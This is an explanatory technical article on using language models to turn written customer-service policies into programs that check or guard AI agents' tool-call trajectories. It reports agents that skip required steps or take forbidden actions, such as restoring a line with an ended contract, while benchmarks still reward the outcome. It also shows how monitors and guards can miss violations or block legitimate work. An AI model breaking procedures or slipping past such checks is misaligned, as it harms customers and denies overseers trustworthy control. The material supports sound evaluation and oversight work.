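# Using language models to turn written operating policies into programs that check what AI agents did

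## What does it mean to turn a written policy into a trajectory checker?

A trajectory checker is a program that reads the record of what an AI agent did and reports whether the agent followed a rule. The agents here are language models with tools, which are functions the model can call to look something up or change it, such as fetching an order, issuing a refund or rebooking a flight. A shop or airline that puts such an agent in front of customers also gives it an operating policy, a document in ordinary prose, much like a staff manual, that sets out how the agent must do its work. A computer cannot run prose, so anyone who wants to audit thousands of conversations must first turn sentences like "check the status first" into tests with definite answers, which a language model can now do.

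The tests run on the agent's trajectory, also called its trace: the ordered record of one run, with every message in both directions, every tool call with its arguments, and every result that came back. Take this rule from an online shop:

> Before cancelling an order, look up its status and obtain the customer's explicit confirmation; only pending orders may be cancelled.

It condenses a real one. The retail policy that Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, wrote for their customer-service benchmark has the line "you should check its status before taking the action", and it also requires an explicit yes from the customer before any change to the database. A run that keeps the rule could go like this:

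1. The customer writes that order W1 is no longer needed and asks the agent to cancel it.
2. The agent calls `get_order(W1)`.
3. The tool returns the record of W1, with the status "pending".
4. The agent sets out the order and the refund and asks whether to go ahead.
5. The customer answers yes.
6. The agent calls `cancel_order(W1)`.
7. The tool reports that W1 now has the status "cancelled".

Call this trajectory A. The table sets it beside three variations.

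| Trajectory | Events, in order | Orders at the end | Rule kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Looks up W1 (pending); customer confirms W1; cancels W1 | W1 cancelled | Yes |
| B | Cancels W1; looks up W1 and gets an out-of-date record that still shows "pending"; customer confirms W1; cancels W1 again | W1 cancelled | No |
| C | Looks up W1 (pending); customer confirms W1; cancels W2 | W2 cancelled, W1 still pending | No |
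| D | Customer asks to cancel W1; looks up W1 (delivered); explains that the order no longer qualifies; cancels nothing | W1 still delivered | Yes |

In B, the agent cancels once without asking, then performs a lookup, a confirmation and a cancellation in the proper sequence. A checker that only searches for that sequence will pass B. C has the right kinds of event in the right sequence, but they concern the wrong order number. Nothing in D needed a confirmation, so a checker that always requires one will fail an agent that did nothing wrong.

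### What a correct final state can hide

Most published scores for customer-service agents come from a different kind of test, which checks the final state. τ²-bench is the usual example, and much of the evidence on policy checking comes from its runs. Its three domains are retail (115 tasks), airline (50 tasks) and telecom (114 tasks). In each task, the agent has to follow the domain's policy while it uses tools on a mock database and talks to a customer simulated by a second language model working from a script. In telecom, the customer also has tools and can toggle airplane mode or reseat a SIM card when the agent asks.

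Barres and colleagues allow a task to use five kinds of success criterion: a check of the final database, assertions about the final state of the world, a check that the agent conveyed certain information, natural-language assertions about the conversation, and a check that particular actions occurred. Some of these can judge the agent's path, but in practice the reward depends mainly on the end state. The benchmark's paper describes the telecom tasks as using only the assertions about the final state. For airline and retail, *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) describes success as two rule-based checks, one on the database after the conversation and one on the information conveyed. Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, which Barres dates to March 2026, extends the benchmark with voice conversations and a banking domain, where success again means that the agent made the correct updates to the database.

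If the customer wanted W1 cancelled in A, B and C, the database check passes A and fails C. It also passes B, because W1 ends up cancelled as it should. D passes too, but on weak grounds. A sample airline task on EvalScope's *tau3 bench* page is similar to D, in that a customer wants to cancel a reservation and the agent should refuse. The task lists no expected actions and no information to convey. It includes a note that the agent should refuse, but the reward depends only on the database and on communication. An agent would therefore earn full marks by leaving the reservation alone, even if it never looked up the reservation.

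Runs like B do occur. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) examines 456 released τ²-bench telecom runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In one of them, the agent looks up a suspended phone line and reads that its contract ended on 31 January 2025. The policy forbids restoring such a line. After the customer pays an overdue bill, the agent restores the line and then hands the case to a human colleague. The benchmark gives the run a full score because it requires only the hand-over. In 32 runs the agent received a record of an ended contract. It restored the line in 30 of those, and the benchmark rewarded 22 of the 30.

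Estimates that count more kinds of violation are higher, but they need more careful interpretation. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for a run that reaches the right end state through a violation. On τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, it reports that corrupt successes made up between 27% (GPT-5) and 78% (Mistral-Large-3) of all reported successes. A language model flagged these cases, and the researchers confirmed roughly 94 to 95% of the 131 flagged airline cases when they reviewed them all, but that review cannot show how many violations the model missed. The definition also covers misquoted policies, invented prices and unanswered questions as well as forbidden actions, so the share of successes with a broken procedure in the narrow sense must be smaller. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) likewise found a procedural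 violation in 48 of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with perfect τ²-bench reward, though the most common violation across its Claude runs was a mild one, writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message.

The agent in B had no way of knowing that the order was pending or that the customer wanted it cancelled. If both were true, skipping the checks may have done no harm in that run, but an agent that habitually skips them will eventually try to cancel an order that has already shipped. In other procedures, the skipped step is the main reason the procedure exists. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes a loan agent that goes straight to approval without the risk assessment, so the applicant gets the loan and the lender takes on a risk that nobody assessed.

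### Ways to grade the procedure

An engineer can read the policy and write the checker by hand. JourneyBench, a benchmark by Balaji and colleagues, comes close to this. A language model drafted procedure graphs for ten domains, and five contact-centre workers reviewed each one. Only the four graphs that all five approved were kept, and the benchmark uses three of them. Each graph specifies the exact sequence of tool calls that a given case requires. The benchmark compares the agent's calls with that sequence and scores the conversation zero if any call is missing, extra or misplaced. This check takes little compute and gives the same answer every time, but it is stricter than most policies. For example, an agent that looked up W1 twice before cancelling would fail, even though the shop's rule doesn't forbid a second lookup.

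Tests written by people can also be wrong. The τ³-Bench release fixed the older airline, retail and telecom tasks, and the faults Sierra lists include incorrect expected actions and ambiguities. Cao and colleagues found τ-bench tasks that left out legitimate ways of solving the customer's problem.

Alternatively, a language model and the software around it can act as the translator, turning the policy's prose into a checking program. The translation happens once per policy, and from then on ordinary code does the grading. People can read and correct that code, but a misreading in the translation repeats on every run the program grades.

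The remaining option is to use an LLM judge instead of a program. The judge is a language model that reads the policy and the trajectory and gives a new verdict for each run. Cao and colleagues used GPT-5 this way. A judge copes well with the part of the shop's rule that is hardest to program, which is deciding whether a customer's message amounts to explicit confirmation. Code can directly compare lookups, order numbers and statuses because the trajectory records them as structured data, but confirmation appears in free text. A checker for this rule therefore needs a way to turn messages into true-or-false facts, and if it uses a language model for that, the distinction between checker and judge becomes less clear.

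### Before the call or after the run

The same translated rule can serve as a plain checker, which grades a finished run, or as a guard, which runs before each tool call and can block it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from academic and industry security researchers, bases its whole proposal on a guard, which it calls by the older name "reference monitor". The monitor permits or rejects each action the agent requests, and it sits outside the model so that the model's errors cannot disable it. A guard would have stopped the first cancellation in B and the cancellation of W2 in C.

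A guard must decide using only the run so far. That is enough for the shop's rule, which depends only on what happened before the cancellation: whether there was a lookup, whether there was a yes, and what the status was. Some rules that appear to concern the future can be reworded to concern only the past, as Huang shows for the telecom prohibition. "Once a record shows an ended contract, never restore the line" is violated by exactly the same finished runs as "at every restoration, no earlier record showed an ended contract", and a guard can apply the second wording. Other rules can't be handled this way. The telecom policy also requires a diagnostic after each repair, and a guard can't make an agent run one by refusing calls. Only a checker that sees the whole run can tell that the diagnostic never happened.

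When Huang replayed a guard for the ended-contract rule over the recorded runs, it rejected all 30 forbidden restorations. This is good evidence about the guard's logic, but not about how the runs would have ended if the guard had been active. An agent whose action is refused does something else next, and the recordings contain only what the agent did without the guard.

### When a translation counts as correct

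*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* sets out the natural standard that the prose policy and the formal policy must agree on what to allow in every state the system can reach. This standard is meant for guards, but the same idea applies to finished runs. Let *N*(*t*) be the verdict that the prose warrants on a trajectory *t*, and *P*(*t*) the program's verdict. The translation is correct if *P*(*t*) = *N*(*t*) for every trajectory *t* that could occur in the deployment.

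A checker can disagree with the policy by failing a run that kept it, which is a false alarm, or by passing a run that broke it, which is a missed violation. A checker that demands a confirmation in every run raises a false alarm on D, and one that ignores order numbers misses the violation in C. Whether a checker is correct depends on which runs "could occur". In a shop where each customer can only have one open order at a time, C cannot happen, so a checker that ignores order numbers might be correct. The same code would be wrong in a shop where customers can have several open orders.

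Nobody can test this standard directly, partly because there are too many possible trajectories. The retail domain of τ²-bench, for example, has 13 read and write tools, which allow 13¹⁰ (about 138 billion) different sequences of ten calls. That count excludes the arguments to each call (the mock database holds 1,000 orders) and the text of any messages.

The deeper problem is with *N*, because prose does not assign a verdict to every trajectory. The rule leaves unclear whether the customer's opening request counts as explicit confirmation, whether the confirmation must come after the lookup or the two can come in any order before the cancellation, and whether "pending" refers to the true state of the order or to the last record the agent read. B's second cancellation passes under one reading of "pending" and fails under the other, although the first cancellation breaks the rule on any reading.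 Two careful people could write different checkers for this sentence and each defend their own. An automatic check of whether the program agrees with the prose would also have to interpret the prose, so its answer would be only probable, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out.

Writing the checker twice does not solve this problem. Huang used two separately written programs to check runs against twenty telecom rules that people had audited. The programs agreed on all 9,120 combinations of rule and run. But both were based on the same rule texts, so, as Huang notes, their agreement tests the code but not the interpretation of the rules.

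The position paper therefore proposes three ways to relax the standard, each of which it treats as an open research problem. The first is to fix in advance what the terms mean in the particular system, such as which tool result counts as an order's status. The second is to restrict the forms that the prose and the formal policy may take, so that they can be compared more reliably. The third is to accept some disagreement and require the translator to provide a bound on how much remains.

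Day-to-day evaluation mostly uses a weaker test, which compares the checker with the policy rule by rule. Coverage is the share of the policy's rules that the checker represents. The shop's sentence contains three rules (look up first, get confirmation first, pending orders only), so a program that tests the lookup and the status but not the confirmation covers two of them. Faithfulness is whether each rule in the checker requires exactly what the policy requires. A person can estimate both by reading the policy and the checker. Sharma and colleagues did this with very small samples for rules that a model had extracted from the telecom instructions. Of ten sampled rules, nine had full support in the instructions and the tenth had lost its condition. Of ten sampled passages from the instructions, nine appeared in the extracted rules. Losing a condition is a typical failure of faithfulness,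 because a rule that should apply only in certain cases then applies in all of them.

A checker can score well on both measures and still misjudge some trajectories. The coverage figure depends on how many rules someone decides the policy contains. Rules in different sections can also interact. In the τ²-bench retail policy, the section on cancelling requires an order to be pending. Under the section on modifying items, a modified order's status becomes "pending (items modifed)" [sic], and the agent can no longer cancel it. A checker that requires the status to be exactly "pending" handles this correctly, perhaps by luck. One that accepts any status beginning with "pending" looks just as faithful to the section on cancelling, but it will pass every run in which the agent cancels an order after modifying its items.

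## What does one rule look like as a temporal formula, a state machine and Python code?

The shop's cancellation rule is short enough to write out in full as a formula, as a machine and as code. All three versions work from small true-or-false statements about single steps of the run, which logicians call atomic propositions. The rule needs three of them:

- *pending(o)*: at this step, a tool result shows order *o* with the status "pending".
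- *confirmed(o)*: at this step, the customer explicitly agrees to the cancellation of order *o*.
- *cancel(o)*: at this step, the agent calls `cancel_order` on order *o*.

*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) calls the component that supplies these facts a labelling function. The paper proves that its monitor never wrongly reports a rule as broken or kept, as long as the labelling function makes no mistakes. The encodings below depend on the same condition, which is hardest to meet for *confirmed(o)* because customers write free text.

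The encodings also specify three things that the written rule does not. The lookup and the confirmation may come in either order, the customer's opening request does not count as confirmation, and "pending" refers to a record that the agent received, no matter which tool supplied it.

### The temporal formula

Linear temporal logic (LTL) extends ordinary logic with operators about the order of events. Its standard version describes sequences that never end, which suits a server or a traffic light. An agent's run does end, so the variant for finite sequences, LTLf, fits it better. For a run with steps 1 to *n*, the operators have these meanings at step *i*:

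| Operator | Symbol | True at step *i* when |
|---|---|---|
| always φ | G φ | φ holds at every step from *i* to *n* |
| eventually φ | F φ | φ holds at some step from *i* to *n* |
| next φ | X φ | there is a step *i* + 1, and φ holds there |
| φ until ψ | φ U ψ | ψ holds at some step *j* from *i* onwards, and φ holds at every step from *i* to *j* − 1 |
| once φ | O φ | φ holds at some step from 1 to *i* |

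"Next" as defined here is false at the last step of a run, whatever φ is. *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (2025) also gives a weak version, which is true at the last step. Suppose a policy requires a hand-over as the next step after a failed payment. A run that stops right after the failed payment breaks the rule as defined here, but not under the weak version.

With "once", the cancellation rule becomes:

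> G ∀*o* ( cancel(*o*) → ( O pending(*o*) ∧ O confirmed(*o*) ) )

The formula means that whenever the agent cancels an order *o*, some step so far has shown *o* as pending, and the customer has confirmed it at some step so far.

In trajectory A, the only cancellation is at step 6. Step 3 showed W1 as pending and the customer confirmed at step 5, so the formula holds. B begins with a cancellation, so the formula is false from that point on, however orderly the second attempt is. In C, the agent cancels W2 although no earlier step showed W2 as pending, so the formula is false. D contains no cancellation, so the "if" part is never true and the formula holds. A pass like D's is correct but gives little evidence about the agent, which is why Huang's framework counts separately how often a rule applied and how often the agent broke it.

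Without the variable *o*, the formula would be G( cancel → O pending ∧ O confirmed ), and C would pass because *some* order has shown as pending and the customer has confirmed *something* by the time the agent cancels W2. With the variable, the checker collects the order numbers in the run and evaluates one copy of the formula for each. In C, the copy for W1 holds because the agent never cancels W1, but the copy for W2 fails.

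The same device protects customers' data in Agent-C, a guard that Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested on retail and airline agents in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*. One of its rules lets the agent open an order only after a customer lookup has succeeded and returned that order's owner. If the rule did not require the customer to be the order's owner, any logged-in customer could read a stranger's orders.

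The rule can also do without past operators:

> ∀*o* ( ¬cancel(*o*) W pending(*o*) ) ∧ ( ¬cancel(*o*) W confirmed(*o*) )

W is "weak until". It works like "until" but also holds if the left side stays true to the end of the run. Ordinary "until" would require a confirmation in every run, so D would fail.

### The state machine

A state machine for one order needs five states. The table shows the transition for each event. Events not in the table leave the state unchanged.

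| Current state | pending(*o*) | confirmed(*o*) | cancel(*o*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Pending seen | Confirmed | Rejected |
| Pending seen | Pending seen | Ready | Rejected |
| Confirmed | Ready | Confirmed | Rejected |
| Ready | Ready | Ready | Ready |
| Rejected | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |

The checker runs one copy of the machine per order number and fails the run if any copy ends in Rejected. In A, the copy for W1 moves at step 3 from Start to Pending seen, then at step 5 to Ready, where it stays through the cancellation. In B, it goes straight from Start to Rejected, which it cannot leave. C needs two copies because it involves two orders. The copy for W1 reaches Ready, but the copy for W2 is still in Start when the cancellation arrives, so it moves to Rejected. In D, the copy for W1 never leaves Start, because a "delivered" record is none of the three events.

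### The Python function

```python
def check_cancellations(events):
    pending, confirmed = set(), set()
    for e in events:
        if e["type"] == "order_record" and e["status"] == "pending":
            pending.add(e["order"])
        elif e["type"] == "confirmation":
            confirmed.add(e["order"])
        elif e["type"] == "cancel_call":
            assert e["order"] in pending, "no record showed it as pending"
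            assert e["order"] in confirmed, "customer had not confirmed"
```

The function goes through the events in sequence and keeps two sets of order numbers. An assertion stops the program with an error if its condition is false, so a run passes if the function reaches the end.

| Trajectory | Formula | State machine | Python function | Verdict | Formula without *o* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
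| A | Steps 3 and 5 support the cancellation | W1 ends in Ready | Reaches the end | Pass | Pass |
| B | Nothing supports the first cancellation | W1 ends in Rejected | Stops at the first event | Fail | Fail |
| C | Nothing supports cancel(W2) | W1 ends in Ready, W2 in Rejected | Stops at the cancellation | Fail | Pass (wrong) |
| D | No cancellation to support | W1 ends in Start | Reaches the end, no assertion runs | Pass | Pass |

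The three versions agree on every other run too, because each keeps track of the same two facts about each order. They would stop agreeing if the code stored only the *latest* status of each order in a dictionary, as many programmers would write it, instead of collecting every order that was ever pending. If one lookup shows W1 as pending and a second shows it as shipped, the dictionary version fails a later cancellation, while the three versions above pass it. The dictionary version is probably closer to what the shop wants. To match it, the formula needs another past operator, "since", which *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) defines as the past counterpart of "until". The condition becomes that some record showed the order as pending and no record *since* then has shown anything else. The state machine needs extra moves from Ready back to Confirmed and from Pending seen back to Start.

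### From formula to machine

A program can translate any LTLf formula into an equivalent deterministic finite automaton (*DeepDFA*, 2026), which is a state machine with exactly one move from each state for each combination of facts.

The cancellation rule is easy to translate by hand. "Once pending(*o*)" is true now if pending(*o*) is true now, or if "once pending(*o*)" was already true one step ago. The checker therefore only has to store one yes-or-no value for each "once", not the whole run. Two such values have four combinations, which are the states Start, Pending seen, Confirmed and Ready. "Always" adds the fifth state, because one failure makes the whole formula permanently false.

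Operators about the future need a different method, and Alamdari and colleagues use one called formula progression. After each step, the program rewrites the formula into what the rest of the run must satisfy. For example, the telecom requirement of a diagnostic after each repair is G( repair → F diagnostic ). The formula stays the same until the agent makes a repair. The program then adds the condition "eventually diagnostic", which it removes after a diagnostic. This produces only two different formulas, so the equivalent state machine has two states. Alamdari and colleagues rewrite the formula during the run instead of building the machine, so people can read what the agent still has to do, and add or remove rules without recompiling anything.

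The state machine can be far larger than the formula. *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* reports that, in the worst case, the machine's size is doubly exponential in the formula's length for LTLf, but only singly exponential for formulas that use only past operators. This is a reason to use the past operator "once" where a rule allows it, although translating a formula from future to past operators can itself make it exponentially longer. A single rule from a staff manual is usually short enough that this growth doesn't matter.

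Some state machines cannot be translated into LTLf formulas. For example, a two-state machine can check that the agent made an even number of lookups, but no LTLf formula can. LTLf expresses only what *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* calls the star-free regular expressions, which exclude even-or-odd counting. *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (2014) describes a richer logic, LDLf, which removes this limit by adding full regular expressions, though few operating policies will ever need it.

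### What each form handles badly

Policies are also translated into Datalog rules, constraints for an SMT solver, and Amazon's Cedar policy language. The table compares all six forms.

| Form | Memory of earlier steps | Order numbers and amounts | Automatic analysis of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTLf formula | Built in | Needs added variables | Exact, if the formula has no data |
| State machine | Held in the states | Needs a copy per value, or added variables | Exact, if the machine has no data |
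| Python | Whatever the code stores | Any computation | No method works for every program |
| Datalog | Through stored facts about the run | Variables built in | Useful, but sometimes incomplete for recursive rules |
| SMT constraints | One set of variables per step | Built in, with arithmetic | Up to a chosen run length |
| Cedar | None | Only what the request contains | Checks for conflicting and vacuous rules |

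Counting is awkward in plain LTLf. A formula that limits an agent to three refunds has to rule out a fourth, which takes a chain of four "eventually" operators with a "next" between each pair. LTLf can't express a limit on the total amount refunded, because it has no arithmetic. In Python, either limit takes a counter and a comparison.

State machines grow quickly when many things can happen in any order. If a cancellation had five prerequisites instead of two, the machine would need 2⁵ = 32 states to record which of them the agent had met, plus the Rejected state. Listing the allowed sequences one by one would produce 5! = 120 of them. The formula would need only three more "once" clauses.

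A program can check whether two LTLf formulas give the same verdict on every possible run by compiling both into state machines and searching for a run that one accepts and the other rejects. No program can check this for every pair of Python functions, so an auditor who receives a generated Python checker has to read it or test it.

**Datalog** is a rule language from database research. In Datalog, the cancellation rule could take this form:

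```
Deny(a) :- Cancel(a, o), not SeenPending(o).
Deny(a) :- Cancel(a, o), not Confirmed(o).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if" and the comma means "and". The program treats anything it cannot derive from the stored facts as false, so a missing confirmation leads to a denial. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) use such rules in a guard called FORGE. They chose Datalog partly because evaluation always finishes and gives a single answer. On airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench, the median check took under a millisecond. FORGE also covers systems in which several agents act at once and events have no single order. Its facts record which event may have influenced which, and recursive rules trace that influence back through any number of messages.

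**SMT solvers** such as Z3 decide whether a set of constraints can all hold at once and, if so, produce an example. To express order, the translator gives each step of an imaginary run its own variables, up to a fixed number of steps. The cancellation rule then requires that if step *i* cancels *o*, some earlier step shows *o* as pending and some earlier step confirms it. *MANTRA* (2026) uses this kind of encoding for a warehouse rule that lets the agent assign a picker only after an inventory check. The solver can then search, without example trajectories, for a run on which two descriptions of the same procedure disagree, but it cannot rule out a disagreement in a run longer than the step limit. Kamath and colleagues use a solver inside their guard to test whether the run so far plus the proposed call still satisfies the rules.

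**Cedar** is a language for access control. A rule permits or forbids an action by a given user on a given resource, with optional "when" and "unless" conditions (*AutoCedar*, 2026). Cedar evaluates each request with no memory of earlier ones. The sixth step of A and the first step of B both make the request `cancel_order(W1)`, so a checker given only this request must return the same verdict for both, and one of those verdicts will be wrong. Huang proves more generally that a checker cannot be right about two situations that look identical to it but deserve opposite verdicts.

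A Cedar rule can still help with ordering if the surrounding software remembers the run and attaches the result to each request:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"cancel_order", resource)
unless { context.seen_pending && context.confirmed };
```

In that case, the software that sets `seen_pending` does the temporal checking, and reading the rule won't reveal an error there. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) translate agent instructions into Cedar and list temporal conditions as future work. They chose Cedar because security engineers can read it and its tools can detect rules that contradict each other or have no effect.

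### Verdicts during the run and at its end

Alamdari and colleagues give a rule one of three verdicts during a run: violated if every possible continuation breaks it, satisfied if every possible continuation keeps it, and undecided otherwise. The cancellation rule becomes violated at the first step of B and at the last step of C. It can't become satisfied before a run ends, because the agent could still cancel another order without asking, so even A passes only at the end.

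*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) defines a bad prefix as a partial run that already makes a violation certain, whatever happens next. Its guard applies only rules that have bad prefixes and leaves the rest for a check at the end. The rule about diagnostics after repairs has no bad prefix, since the diagnostic could always come later. If the policy instead required the diagnostic within three steps of the repair, a checker could report a violation once three steps had passed without one, although by then no guard could prevent it.

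"Undecided" covers two situations. After a repair without a diagnostic, the run would fail if it stopped now, whereas A would pass. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020), a paper on business processes, therefore uses four values instead of three and labels each state of the compiled machine with one of them.

A monitor should also compile the rules together, as well as one by one. Suppose the telecom policy also forbade every tool call after a hand-over to a human. An agent that makes a repair and then hands over has not yet permanently broken either rule, because it could still run the diagnostic that the first rule requires and it has made no forbidden call. But running the diagnostic would now break the second rule, so no continuation can satisfy both. Only a machine built from the two rules together will detect this at the hand-over.

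### AgentLTL: a score from reference runs

AgentLTL is a language for such checks, with LTLf's future operators, variables, and predicates that users can write in code. It also has built-in atoms, which are convenient but imprecise. `Before(get_order, cancel_order)` compares the first call to each tool by name, so it is true of C and false of D, where the agent never calls `cancel_order`. In the language's formal definition, the built-in atoms also apply to the whole run instead of the current step. Taken literally, this makes "always, if search then eventually cite" true of a run where the agent cites first and searches afterwards. An engineer would have to write the cancellation rule with custom predicates. Checking the confirmation would need extra data, because the AgentLTL trace contains only tool calls and their results.

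Elkoussy and Perez avoid translation from prose altogether. Their benchmark has 12 procedures over arithmetic tools with names like `tool_a`. For each task, a Python function carries out the procedure correctly, and the framework turns this reference run into constraints in six layers:

1. the right branch (weight 2)
2. arguments taken from the prompt (1.5)
3. the order of the whole sequence (4)
4. the order of particular pairs of calls (3)
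5. the number of calls to each tool (3)
6. exact arguments, including computed ones (1)

The compliance score is 1 minus the total weight of the broken constraints divided by the total weight of all constraints. Suppose the shop uses A as its reference run and derives six constraints from it, with no branches or computed values involved:

| Constraint | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls `get_order` with W1 | 1.5 | kept | kept | kept |
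| Calls `cancel_order` with W1 | 1.5 | kept | kept | broken |
| Sequence contains `get_order`, later `cancel_order` | 4 | kept | kept | kept |
| First `get_order` comes before first `cancel_order` | 3 | kept | broken | kept |
| Calls `get_order` exactly once | 3 | kept | kept | kept |
| Calls `cancel_order` exactly once | 3 | kept | broken | kept |
| **Score** | 16 in total | 1.00 | 1 − 6/16 = 0.63 | 1 − 1.5/16 = 0.91 |

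C scores 0.91 although the agent cancelled an order that the customer wanted to keep. Elkoussy and Perez gave arguments low weights so that one early arithmetic slip wouldn't ruin the score of an otherwise orderly run. They also use the score as a training reward, where partial credit helps. For an audit, a shop would do better to look at the individual constraints, which AgentLTL also reports.

Another drawback of reference runs is that they make one correct order compulsory. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94% of its benchmark runs but passed only 15% of the checks on the whole sequence. Elkoussy and Perez attribute many such failures to shortcuts, such as making calls in parallel that should have been sequential. Some of these shortcuts break the stated procedure without affecting the answer. Whether that matters depends on why the procedure fixes the order, which a reference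 run doesn't record. Someone also has to produce the reference run, and Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge that in real deployments domain experts would have to write the constraints.

### Sapien: patterns that carry data

*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines order and data differently, using regular expressions, the pattern notation programmers use to search text. In a Sapien policy, the patterns describe tool calls. A dot means "then", a plus sign means "or", and a star means "any number of times". A double bar lets subtasks interleave, so one short expression covers all 90 orders of three independent two-step subtasks. A call can also store its result under a name for later Python predicates to use. The lookup half of the cancellation rule could read `get_order@rec . cancel_order(order_id=PREDICATE(is_pending))`, where `is_pending` accepts an order number only if `rec` shows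 that same order as pending. This pattern blocks the first cancellation in B and the cancellation of W2 in C. To enforce it, Sapien compiles the pattern into a state machine and keeps the stored values alongside the current state. Languages designed for analysis in advance usually restrict such data comparisons to simple equality. Sapien drops this restriction because it evaluates predicates only during the run, on actual values. A Sapien pattern lists what the agent *may* do, whereas the temporal formula forbids one thing and allows the rest. This pattern would therefore block a harmless second lookup unless its author added a star. It also can't include the customer's confirmation, which is not a tool call. Sapien is built for general-purpose assistants, and a language model writes a new policy for each user request instead of translating a standing manual once.

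## How does a language model carry out the translation?

Most translators are pipelines in which ordinary software prepares the policy for a language model, checks what the model returns, and calls the model again if it finds a problem. ToolGuard, which IBM researchers built to turn company policies into Python guards, is a well-documented example. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes its design and reports tests on the airline domain of τ-bench. In the main configuration, GPT-4o reads the policy and GPT-4.1 writes the code. A full pipeline has about eight steps, although few systems include them all.

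### Step 1: cut the prose into single rules

After this step, the shop's sentence about cancellations is a numbered list, and each entry keeps the words it came from:

| Rule | Requirement | Source words |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Look up the order's status before cancelling it | "look up its status" |
| R2 | Obtain the customer's explicit confirmation before cancelling | "obtain the customer's explicit confirmation" |
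| R3 | Cancel only orders that are pending | "only pending orders may be cancelled" |

The source words let a reviewer compare each entry with the policy, and they make it harder for the model to invent rules. ToolGuard builds its list in several passes. GPT-4o first lists the rules that apply to each tool, giving each rule a name, a description and references to the document. ToolGuard then prompts it for rules it missed, three times by default in the current version, according to the package's download page, PyPI's *AI Agents Policy Adherence*. Later passes split compound rules, merge duplicates and correct the references.

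### Step 2: list the available vocabulary

A program can only test what appears in the record, so the translator needs a list of tools, arguments and result fields. In the shop's list, `get_order(order_id)` returns a result with a `status` field, and `cancel_order(order_id)` cancels the order. The translator can now replace "look up" and "pending" in R1 and R3 with a tool call and a field, but R2 still has to refer to the messages.

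ToolGuard takes its list of tools from an OpenAPI file, a standard machine-readable description of functions. Ordinary code turns the file into a skeleton program with data types, function signatures and an empty guard for each tool. For the airline domain, the skeleton was over 800 lines long.

Other systems define the vocabulary differently. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) presents a compiler that uses conditions people write in advance. It has 34 conditions, such as "cabin is basic economy", for the three τ²-bench domains. Two tables record which tools can fulfil each condition and which arguments the condition reads. *QuadSentinel* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) instead has GPT-4o write the conditions as it reads the policy. In the paper's example, a ban on publishing sensitive information becomes two conditions, `sensitive_info` and `publish_content`, and a rule that they must never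 both be true.

### Step 3: attach each rule to the tools it governs

All three of the shop's rules now have the label `cancel_order`. A guard uses the label to decide which calls to check, and a checker uses it to find the relevant events.

A wrong label can make an agent useless. The retail policy of τ²-bench requires agents to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. NOMOS's model attached this rule to every tool, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so a guard with that rule would have blocked the agent permanently. In the shop, attaching R2 to `get_order` would require the agent to get the customer's confirmation before reading the order.

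Zwerdling and colleagues matched policy passages to the 14 airline tools by hand and compared the models' choices with their own. GPT-4o found 77% of the passages that belonged to a tool, and 88% of the passages it chose were correct. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found only 57%. Missed passages are the more serious problem, because a reviewer can remove a wrong passage more easily than notice a missing one. When the researchers added irrelevant rules to the policy, GPT-4o's F1 score, which combines the two percentages, fell from 0.80 to between 0.65 and 0.73. This suggests that models may do worse on real company manuals, which tend to be much longer than the benchmark's policy.

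### Step 4: set aside rules that no program can decide

ToolGuard's model next reviews whether a guard could enforce each rule before the call with the call's arguments, the chat history and other tools. It archives the rules that fail, with an explanation. *TellOnce* (2026), which turns users' corrections of coding agents into lasting rules, sorts rules into four groups instead of two: those a program checks, those a language model checks, those the agent receives as unchecked guidance, and those left inactive because their meaning is unclear. Under that scheme, R1 and R3 would go to a program, and R2 to a language model that reads the messages.

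Some rules should be sorted differently for a checker than for a guard. For example, ToolGuard's review would archive the telecom rule that requires a diagnostic after each repair, but a checker can keep it. Archiving rules also lowers coverage, so an auditor needs to see the archived rules alongside the pass rate.

### Step 5: generate the formula or code

In ToolGuard's design, each rule becomes its own Python function, and the guard for a tool calls all of them. For the shop, the result could look like this:

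```python
def guard_cancel_order(order_id, history, api):
    require_lookup(order_id, history)         # R1
    require_confirmation(order_id, history)   # R2
    require_pending(order_id, api)            # R3

def require_pending(order_id, api):
    if api.get_order(order_id).status != "pending":
        raise PolicyViolation("Only pending orders may be cancelled")
```

The guard blocks the call if any of the functions raises an error, so rules with alternatives are easy to translate incorrectly. For example, the airline policy allows a cancellation within 24 hours of booking *or* if the airline cancelled the flight. If step 1 splits these into separate rules with separate functions, the guard will block any cancellation that doesn't meet both conditions.

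`require_pending` also interprets "pending" as the order's true state rather than the last record the agent saw, a choice the policy left open. It can check the true state because ToolGuard's guards may call read-only tools, so it fetches the current status itself. The same function would not work as a checker for finished runs. By the time an auditor applies it to trajectory A, the database shows W1 as cancelled, so the function would report a violation. A checker has to take the status from the recorded tool results.

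### Step 6: run mechanical checks

Software can find some faults without interpreting the policy. ToolGuard runs Microsoft's type checker, pyright, on each guard. Pyright would flag code that reads `order.state` when the field is named `status`, but it would miss a guard that wrongly blocked pending orders and allowed all others.

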